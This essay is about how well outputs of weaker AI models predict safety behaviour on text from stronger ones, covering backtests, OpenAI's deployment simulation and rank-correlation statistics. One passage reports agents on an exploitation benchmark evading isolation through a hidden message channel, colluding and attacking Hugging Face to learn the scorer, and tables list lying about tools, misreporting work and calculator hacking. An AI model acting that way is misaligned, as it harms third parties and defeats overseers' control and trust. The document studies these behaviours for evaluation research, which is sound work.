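# When outputs of weaker AI models can stand in for those of stronger ones: criteria for a credible track record

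## Testing a model on text that stronger models have yet to write

Developers of large language models test them for safety before release. In a typical safety evaluation, the evaluator runs the model on a set of inputs and counts how often it does something unwanted, such as helping with a crime, lying about its work or taking an action nobody authorised. People write many of these inputs, but models in use increasingly read text that other models wrote. A coding agent (a model that works on its own for long stretches, with tools such as a terminal and a browser) reads notes left by the agent that had the job before it. A model that grades answers reads the answers of other models, and a model that monitors agents reads their logs.

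A model that reads text from other models may stay in service while those models get better. To learn how it will behave then, an evaluator would need text from systems that do not exist yet. The evaluator can only test it on text from existing systems, and must decide when to trust the results. One basis for trust is a track record. If evaluators have made predictions this way through several rounds of new models, and the predictions came true, the next prediction deserves some trust. How much depends on what the record contains and how it was produced.

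The *source model* writes the input, and the *tested model* reads it. The evaluator measures the tested model's behaviour. A *proxy input* is material from an available, weaker source model that the evaluator uses in place of material a stronger one would produce. A *generation transition* is the step from one source model to its stronger successor. The length of a track record is the number of transitions it covers, because a forecast could have failed at each one.

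### Why the source of a text could matter

Language models are sensitive to the exact form of what they read. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for discriminatory language from a standard benchmark but did not consistently refuse related versions of it. An evaluator cannot avoid this problem by describing a future input and asking the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that models respond differently when asked how they would react to a jailbreak (a prompt built to get past a model's safety training) than when they receive one.

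Text by AI also differs measurably from text by people. The studies collected in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) found that AI text has a narrower vocabulary, more positive sentiment and recognisable habits of style. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that machine-written texts cluster together in a detector's internal representation, while human texts are scattered around them. So even if a model behaves well on human-written inputs, the evaluator has barely tested it on the kind of text that AI writes. Nobody can yet measure what text from the next generation of models will be like.

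The effect that text from capable agents can have on its readers probably matters more than its style. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave each other messages in the cache of a shared package repository, a store from which programs download code, by writing the text into directory names. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most seem to have hoped to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the case. It was published by METR, a nonprofit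 that evaluates AI models, whose investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. METR thinks the agents may have taken requests and assignments on the board as instructions. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Messages could also hold agents back. When one agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

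About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased internal model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The copies of Sol were therefore reading a board that the internal model had presumably written most of. Human-written test prompts are very unlikely to include anything like it.

Participation in the attack seems to have depended a good deal on what the messages enabled agents to do. About 20% of the agents on the board took part until one of them confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, after which participation rose above 90%. A weaker source model might have posted the same appeals for help without the working method. An evaluator who tested agents on those messages would have learned how agents respond to appeals, but little about how they respond to a method that works.

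However, the incident has no comparison group, because nobody gave the same agents the same requests worded by a person or a weaker model. The agents also had reasons to cheat regardless of how the requests were worded, since the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison on a tamer task. They studied judges, which are models trained to pick the better of two answers to a question. They sorted nine source models by how often each solved an Olympiad-style mathematics problem in a single attempt. The four weak models succeeded 17 to 26% of the time, and the five strong ones 42 to 50%. The researchers then trained judges on the weak models' answers and tested each judge on new answers from both groups. Every combination of judge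 model and training method was less accurate on the stronger group's answers.

Some of that loss reflects unfamiliarity, because judges trained on strong answers did better on strong answers. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and picking the right answer to a mathematics problem is not a safety behaviour. Still, the same judge's measured performance fell when stronger models wrote the answers, so an evaluator cannot assume that a score obtained with today's source model will hold for a different one.

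Evaluators cannot use the obvious remedy, testing on the stronger model's text, because that text does not exist yet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, counts this among the basic obstacles to predicting how an AI will behave. For example, an evaluator might want to know what a system would do if somebody had cured cancer or factored RSA-2048 (a number so large that nobody has found its prime factors, a difficulty that encryption relies on). To test this conclusively, the evaluator would have to give the system the cure or the factors, and has neither.

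Evaluators could fake such inputs. Carlsmith considers faking at length for the related purpose of showing an AI a false opportunity to seize power. He worries that some fakes, especially those that depend on large technological advances, may be much harder to produce than to detect. The same applies to text. A current model can imitate a smarter model's style when asked, but what it writes won't include a working attack that it cannot find.

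### The direct backtest

Although evaluators cannot check proxy inputs against the future, they can *backtest* older ones by comparing what they would have predicted from those inputs with what happened once the later model arrived. The most direct backtest changes only the source model.

1. The evaluator fixes a tested model *M*, together with its standing instructions, its tools and its settings.
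2. Source model *k* writes inputs for a set of tasks. The evaluator runs *M* on them and records, for each behaviour of interest, the rate *r*(*M*, *k*) at which it occurs.
3. From these rates, and from the rates on earlier sources if there are any, the evaluator forecasts *r*(*M*, *k*+1), the rate on text from the successor.
4. Once source model *k*+1 exists, it writes inputs for the same tasks from the same prompts. The evaluator runs the unchanged *M* on them and grades the results in the same way.
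5. The evaluator scores the forecast against the measured rate.

Suppose the behaviour is obeying a planted instruction, meaning that an agent carries out an order from another agent's message that its user never gave. In this invented example, *M* does this on 20 of 10,000 messages from one source model and on 40 of 10,000 from the next. The evaluator expects the doubling to continue and forecasts 80 for the source model after that. When that model arrives, the count is 160. The evaluator correctly predicted an increase but underestimated the count by a factor of two. A convenient measure is the *multiplicative error*, the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller, which here is 160/80 = 2. It would also be 2 if the count had been 40.

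Whether an error of 2 is good depends on how well a simpler forecast would have done. The standard comparison is the *persistence baseline*, the forecast that every rate stays as it was in the previous generation. In the example, that forecast is 40, with an error of 4. An evaluator who measures *M* on proxy inputs and reports the result as the rate to expect from a stronger source has made exactly the persistence forecast. To beat it, the evaluator needs something more, such as a trend over several sources, a correction learned from past misses, or stronger proxy inputs (made, say, by having the weaker model write a hundred versions and keeping the most effective).

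Holding everything else fixed is hard because companies retire models, and a backtest cannot run without the model it tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the internal model that most of the agents ran on, and METR could not query it even during its investigation.

Grading can also become less reliable as source models get stronger. Evaluators often leave the grading to another AI, which has to read both the source model's text and the tested model's reaction to it. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one instance it did not state clearly that an agent's use of stolen credentials was plainly malicious. If stronger source models write more persuasive text, such a grader could report a falling rate of misbehaviour while the true rate rises. People would need to regrade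 a sample by hand at each transition.

An evaluator can run this test before the stronger model is released by using two public source models and treating the older one as today's model and the newer one as the future model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in one of the comparisons in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had begun with its predecessor and on conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.4 itself.

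Two related lines of research are easy to confuse with this one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used weak models to label training data for strong ones and measured how much the strong models learned, whereas a backtest uses the weak model's text only for testing. Capability forecasting predicts what the next model will be able to do, while the forecast here is about how an existing reader will react to the next model's text.

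### What a proxy can be used to claim

An evaluator who has run a tested model on proxy inputs and says "the proxy worked" could be making any of five claims about how the model behaves on a stronger model's text. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest, again using the example of the planted instruction.

| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of failure will appear | Agents will begin to forward planted instructions to other agents | A large sample turns up no such case |
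| The rate will rise or fall | Agents will obey planted instructions more often than now | The rate stays level or moves the other way |
| The risks fall in this order | Obeying planted instructions will be more common than leaking passwords, and leaking passwords more common than deleting files | A pair comes out in the wrong order |
| The rate is about this | Agents will obey 0.8% of planted instructions, within a factor of two | The rate lands outside 0.4 to 1.6% |
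| The rate is at most this | Agents will obey no more than 2% | The rate exceeds 2% |

The claims support different decisions. A warning of a new kind of failure lets a developer watch for it. An ordering helps a safety team with limited time decide which safeguard to build first, even if every rate behind it is off by a factor of ten in the same direction. A rate lets a developer estimate the number of failures. At 0.8%, a system that meets a thousand planted instructions a day will obey about eight of them. A developer needs a ceiling to say that a system is safe enough to release.

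The ranking of these claims by strength depends only partly on which claims imply others. Accurate rates for every behaviour would also give the direction of each change and the ordering, so a claim about rates implies those weaker claims. A ceiling implies none of them, and a ceiling of 100% is always correct. A ceiling still ranks as the strongest claim because one low enough to be useful has to hold for whatever the stronger model writes, including kinds of message that nobody thought to test.

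Sampling statistics are of limited help here. If *M* obeys none of 10,000 planted instructions, a standard calculation puts the true rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. (This is the rate *p* at which 10,000 clean results in a row would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05.) That bound applies to further messages from the same source model. Another million clean results from that model would tighten it about a hundredfold but add no information about the successor. How much one source differs from the next is a separate uncertainty, and only past transitions give direct evidence of it.

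Williams and colleagues score their own forecasts on three of the five: whether they missed a type of failure, whether they got the direction right, and how close they came to the rate.

### From a record to trust

Suppose that evaluators have run backtests over several transitions and the forecasts did well. The argument from there to trusting the next forecast has three premises:

1. Past forecasts of this kind, made from proxy inputs, succeeded.
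2. Nobody selected the record for its success.
3. The next generation transition resembles the past ones in the respects that made those forecasts succeed.

Therefore the next forecast of this kind deserves trust.

The argument is inductive, so all three premises can be true and the next forecast can still fail. The record supports the conclusion only to a degree, and a longer record supports it more strongly. The conclusion is also limited to forecasts "of this kind". Ten correct calls on whether a rate would rise or fall are a reason to believe the eleventh such call, but hardly any reason to believe a forecast of a ceiling. Success also has to be measured against a baseline, because when rates barely move, the persistence forecast and nearly every other forecast will look excellent.

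Outsiders can check from published numbers that the forecasts succeeded, but they also need to know the record's history to tell whether anyone selected it. If an evaluator tries forty proxies on past models and publishes the one that fits, the table looks the same as if the evaluator had tried only that one. The table is accurate, but it does not establish a track record.

No record can establish that the next transition will resemble earlier ones, but Carlsmith gives an example that makes this assumption seem reasonable, at least sometimes. An AI is trained never to press a button that would give it extra computing power, but during training it never meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins football team. To predict whether it will press the button when it first meets one, the trainers can hold back fans of other teams (the Jets, the Patriots, the Bills), introduce them one group at a time, and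 see whether the good behaviour carries over at the first attempt. If it does each time, and the AI is not deliberately misleading its testers, there is no special reason to expect it to press the button when it meets a Dolphins fan. A record of backtests rests on the same reasoning, with successive source models in place of the groups of fans.

Carlsmith also notes that the comparison has a limit, because the shift that matters may differ in kind from every shift that could be studied beforehand. He thinks new capabilities are especially likely to have effects that nobody could have anticipated. Source models that each write slightly more persuasive messages than the last are much like successive groups of fans. The first source model that can post a working method for breaking into another company's servers is different, because a record built before it arrived contains no transition of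 that kind.

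## The closest existing record: OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has the closest thing to such a record, although the company built it for a slightly different purpose. Before releasing a model, OpenAI wants to know how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues estimate this by taking conversations that people had with the current model, removing its last reply and having the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replies is their forecast, which they can compare with the new model's behavior with real users a few weeks after release.

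The old conversations are proxy inputs because they contain the old model's replies. In testing, GPT-5.4 received conversations in which its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had written all the AI's replies. After release, its conversations contained its own earlier replies. So GPT-5.2 was the source model and GPT-5.4 the tested model, but the forecast was about conversations in which GPT-5.4 was also the source.

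### From old conversations to a forecast

1. The team draws user messages at random from conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the one ChatGPT runs in.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
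4. The team fixes a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. A grader model applies the prompts, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader applies the same prompts to the new model's replies to real users.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses anything that develops over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

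The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The four deployments give three transitions from one model to the next. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were *outcome-blind*, meaning the team fixed them before looking at the results, but it reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

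The team tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded everything, so the study shows how well the simulation predicts that model's labels. If newer models deceive users in ways the grader cannot recognise, those cases are missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the forecast still looks accurate.

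### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Most of these behaviours are rare. The grader flagged extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, and fabricated facts, the model's most common fault, in 322. An error of 10 per 100,000 would be more than twice the rate of extremist content but only about 3% of the rate of fabricated facts, so the team mostly reports the multiplicative error.

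Ratios don't work when a count is zero, so the team uses Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a case to every count and one reply to every total. *K* cases in *N* replies become a rate of (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). If a sample of 100,000 replies contains no cases, its estimated rate is about 0.5 per 100,000. If the real rate is 5 per 100,000, the estimate is off by a factor of about 10. With no cases in 200,000 replies, the factor would be about 20. For the rarest behaviours, the measured error therefore depends partly on how much data the evaluator had.

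For its formal tests the team used another score, the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is *p*, and *K* of *N* replies turn out bad, the score per reply is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

This score measures how much the outcome would surprise somebody who believed the forecast. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true rate. However, the score gives much more weight to common behaviours. For example, the simulation underestimated the rate of GPT-5.4's extremist content by a factor of 3.5 and the rate of its fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5, but the error on fabricated facts worsened the score about 40 times as much, relative to a perfect forecast. Neither score accounts for how harmful a behaviour is.

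### Direction of change

The team compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI publishes the test's results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The test covers nine of the 20 categories, giving 27 cases across three transitions.

The team forecasts a direction by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so any bias that affects both equally cancels out. The table shows how often each method was right. The second and fourth rows follow from the team's published case-by-case results.

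| Cases | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Real rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All except extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of every large change except one. It predicted that sexual content would fall by a third from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose by two thirds. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. Some of those changes were tiny, however. For example, self-harm content was counted as falling when it went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 replies.

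Much of the simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts comes from extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change there at every transition, and the team scored each of these ties as a miss. Three of the test's six misses on large changes are these ties. Without extremism, the simulation leads by 9 to 7 out of 10 on large changes, and by one case overall. The simulation still works when a fixed set of prompts has become too easy, which is a real advantage. But its 12-to-7 lead on large changes is weaker evidence of its general accuracy than it appears.

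The 27 cases are also not independent, because correctly judging that a model is better behaved overall can make several predictions correct at once. In the GPT-5.2 simulation, the method predicted a fall in all nine categories and was right about six.

Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

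### Rates, and the forecast that nothing changes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 in the forecast rates, with the worst errors roughly ten times as large. Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes (20 categories at three transitions), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is only limited evidence that the simulation forecasts well. Fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremist content, and any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. The persistence baseline does so too. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

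A formal test also found no support for the hypothesis that the simulation is more accurate than persistence. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The team flipped the signs of the 20 category differences in every possible combination, about a million in all, and found that about 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did (*p* ≈ 0.66).

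Six of the 20 categories show how the two forecasts came out level. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use (persistence forecast) | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of persistence | Error of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
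| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 21 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. On the log-likelihood score, its loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the gain from this prediction, and its loss on calculator hacking put it behind overall. The other 17 categories together made little difference, so the result depends on three common behaviours. OpenAI may not measure fabricated facts well, because the process that removes personal details from conversations may cause false alarms for them, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

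Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the result. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most where rates change little. They point out that the simulation had the smaller multiplicative error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

This comparison favours the simulation because it uses the categories that changed most. A persistence forecast's error is the size of the change, so persistence did worst in those categories. An evaluator could not pick them out before release, when nobody knows which rates will change, but could see where the simulation disagrees with persistence. Going by the rounded published rates, the two forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the simulation was closer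 to the truth in four of them. At this transition, an evaluator who saw the simulation predict a large change had about even odds of doing better with the persistence forecast.

Persistence also has a weakness, because it can never predict a new behaviour. In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so earlier rates could not have predicted it. When the team later ran its audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, it found the behaviour.

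For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and its audit of real conversations found none. The team chose this threshold because a behaviour that common would be expected to occur 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. It assumed that its audit catches any behaviour that occurs at least 10 times. The evidence for that assumption comes mainly from calculator hacking, one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

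### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Only the first kind of error concerns proxy inputs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations in the same simulated environment. This gives three rates for each behaviour:

- *A*, GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2 conversations (the forecast)
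- *B*, GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.4 conversations
- *C*, GPT-5.4 in real use (the outcome)

The forecast divided by the outcome is then

*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

*A*/*B* is the effect of using older conversations, since the model and the environment stay the same. *B*/*C* is the effect of the simulated environment, since the model stays the same and both sets of conversations come from its own deployment. These effects can cancel out. If the older conversations halved a rate and the simulated environment doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right despite both errors.

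The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the forecast for calculator hacking that was 21 times too low. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Comparing *A* with *B* comes close to the direct backtest, so it gives the most useful number in the study for anyone who wants to rely on proxy inputs. When the source model changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, none of the 20 rates moves by more than a factor of about 2.5. But the GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January and the GPT-5.4 conversations from March, so people may have been asking for different things. The factor of 2.5 therefore reflects the combined effect of the source model, users' requests and sampling noise, at a single transition. A change in what users asked for could have offset a larger effect of the source model.

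In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than it changed from one deployment to the next. OpenAI updated its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. The team had sampled conversations from a longer period, but it concludes that an evaluator should probably use only the most recent ones.

Williams and colleagues regard many of the environment errors as engineering problems. They mainly suspect a mismatch, since corrected, between the software they used to generate the replies and the software that serves real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) offers some support for this. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error fell to 1.2, and most of the remaining error was consistent with noise. However, that check covered only disallowed content, which does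 not include calculator hacking.

Tool use is harder to simulate because a reply may depend on a web search or on files that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems would risk the harm that the evaluator wants to forecast. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to distinguish the real continuation from the simulated one. When the simulating model had these resources, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when it did not. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

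Success with one model does not guarantee success with the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which the simulated version passed as real 42.6% of the time.

In April 2026, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 made from GPT-5.4 conversations, which it could have checked by July. By then, the repairs had changed the simulation so much that the rates measured in use were no longer comparable with the forecasts, and OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly validate them. An evaluator who improves a method needs to keep the old version running for one more generation, or at least keep its grading fixed, so that the earlier forecasts can still be checked.

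### Conversations from much older models

The team also tested a gap between models much larger than one generation, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in the same 100,000 conversations. The mean multiplicative error against real use was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

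Source models several generations old increased the average error by only about 40%, but most of these inputs contain very little AI-written text. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about 67% of their WildChat sample had two user messages or fewer, so those conversations contain at most one earlier reply by the old model, and often none. The WildChat result mostly shows that requests people typed in 2023 still produce similar faults in newer models.

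Sheahan and Carroll extended the analysis to five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. They found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Such a forecast is precise enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but far too imprecise to support a claim that a rate will stay below some ceiling.

The forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work: misreporting finished work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. The size of that figure is hard to interpret because they also report a mean error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two numbers must come from different calculations. The log-likelihood score was also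 significantly worse for the six, so the weakness is probably real. Sheahan and Carroll attribute it to WildChat containing short chats and hardly any work with tools.

Another disadvantage for outside evaluators is that they usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the mean error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

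### Text from a stronger source

None of these comparisons uses a source model stronger than the tested model. GPT-5.4 was tested on conversations with GPT-5.2 and with itself, and the WildChat source models were weaker still. A model that stays in service while others improve would instead be tested on conversations with stronger models. An example would be to run GPT-5.2 on conversations with GPT-5.4 and check whether its behaviour on older conversations predicted the result. OpenAI had both models and both sets of conversations, but Williams and colleagues do not report that comparison.

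The tested model also reads a mixture of human and AI text. People wrote half of the turns, and for many of the categories, such as sexual content or help with a crime, the person's request probably matters more than how the AI answered a few turns earlier. A rate can therefore hold steady between source models because people keep making the same requests. The AI's turns reach the tested model as its own earlier replies, so it never has to decide whether to trust a message from another agent. The team also left out traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products. Models are much more likely to read each other's work there than in ChatGPT.

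OpenAI has come closer to the missing test with its own coding agents. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continue unfinished work from inside the company. Some of that work came from GPT-5.4 and some from a pre-final version of GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 sometimes continued text written by its stronger successor. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always at low severity, with serious misbehaviour in 0.01% of cases for both. These results pool all the unfinished work, but splitting GPT-5.4's results by which model had written the earlier text would give a small direct backtest with a stronger source.

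## Whether the ordering of risks is preserved

A forecast can rank risks correctly even if every rate it gives is wrong, and a correct ranking is enough for some decisions. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats preserving the order as the minimum requirement for any stand-in. Models that do better on real photographs of faces should also do better on a test made of synthetic faces, though their scores on the two need not match.

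### Measuring agreement between two orders

Suppose an evaluator forecasts four behaviours of an agent that reads other agents' messages. In this invented example, the counts are per 10,000 messages.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast rank | Outcome rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a planted instruction | 40 | 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaking a password | 12 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
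| Deleting files | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Forwarding the instruction to other agents | 2 | 50 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* uses the differences in rank, *d*. For *n* items without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and random orders average 0.

*Kendall's rank correlation* compares items in pairs. Four behaviours make six pairs, and the forecast orders four of those pairs correctly. It wrongly puts forwarding below leaking passwords and below deleting files. Kendall's τ is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs ordered correctly, which is 4/6 or 67%. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy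 minus 1, so either can be calculated from the other. Spearman's coefficient squares the differences in rank, so it penalises a single item far out of place more heavily than τ does.

Short lists are a weak test of forecasting skill because a guess can easily do well by chance. Four behaviours can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of getting the whole order right. Nine of the 24 orders get at least four of the six pairs right, so the forecast in the example is hardly evidence of skill.

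An evaluator who reports that "the order held" could mean any of three things.

| What the evaluator puts in order | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| Risks within one model | Which safeguard to build first |
| Models within one risk | Which model to use where that risk matters |
| Safety measures by their effect | Which measure to adopt |

A proxy's success in preserving one of these orders is weak evidence that it preserves the others. For example, it may correctly show that every model fabricates facts more often than it produces extremist content, yet give no reliable indication of which of two models fabricates more.

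### Twenty risks in one model

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 allow a test of the order of risks within one model. The table ranks the 20 categories from most to least common, using the rates that Williams and colleagues published. The persistence ranks are the categories' ranks for GPT-5.2 in use.

| Behaviour | Outcome | Simulation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 1 | 4 | 1 |
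| Misreporting finished work | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Lying about tools | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Sexual content | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Harassment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hate | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Calculator hacking | 8 | 19 | 15 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Help with violent crime | 12 | 9 | 9 |
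| Graphic violence | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Claiming background work | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Extremism | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Self-harm | 19 | 16 | 18 |
| Remarking that it is being tested | 20 | 18 | 16 |

For the simulation, the squared rank differences add up to 222, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 222)/7,980 ≈ 0.83. For persistence, they add up to 160, so ρ ≈ 0.88. The simulation orders 160 of the 190 pairs correctly (84%), and persistence orders 164 correctly (86%).

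Large differences in frequency inflate the correlation of 0.83, as they did the correlation between the rates themselves. In 150 of the pairs, one behaviour was at least twice as common as the other. The simulation got 135 of these right and persistence got 137. In the 40 closer pairs, the simulation was right 25 times and persistence 27 times, while guessing would be right about 20 times.

Persistence keeps GPT-5.2's order, so the 26 pairs it gets wrong are those that changed places between the two models. A proxy improves on persistence only if it can predict such changes. The simulation predicted 18, of which seven happened, including the one in which lying about tools overtook sexual content, and 11 did not. It missed another 19 changes that did happen. At this transition, when the simulation reversed the order of two risks, an evaluator would have been right more often by keeping the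 old order.

Whether two risks change places depends on the gap between them and on how differently they grow. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, derive such a condition for training choices whose ranking changes as models get larger. For two risks, with A now more common than B, it becomes

(growth factor of B) / (growth factor of A) > (rate of A) / (rate of B)

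GPT-5.2 claimed real-world experiences 2.7 times as often as it produced hateful content. In GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful content was 2.2 times as high, while the rate of these claims fell to 0.7 of its former level. Hateful content therefore increased by a factor of 3.1 relative to the claims. Because this is more than 2.7, hateful content became the more frequent of the two. Collecting more data on current models gives a more precise estimate of the current ratio between two rates, but it doesn't reveal how much each rate will change in the next model.

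When risks grow by similar factors, their order hardly changes, and it is hard to beat a persistence forecast, which assumes the order stays the same. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for models that process images and text, found something similar across languages. The ranking of the riskiest scenarios stayed largely the same, although attack success rates varied.

### One risk far out of place

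The simulation looks worse than persistence only because of calculator hacking, which came 8th in use but 19th in the simulation. This behaviour accounts for 121 of the simulation's total squared rank difference of 222. Without it, the simulation and persistence both have a ρ of 0.92, and each orders 152 of the remaining 171 pairs correctly.

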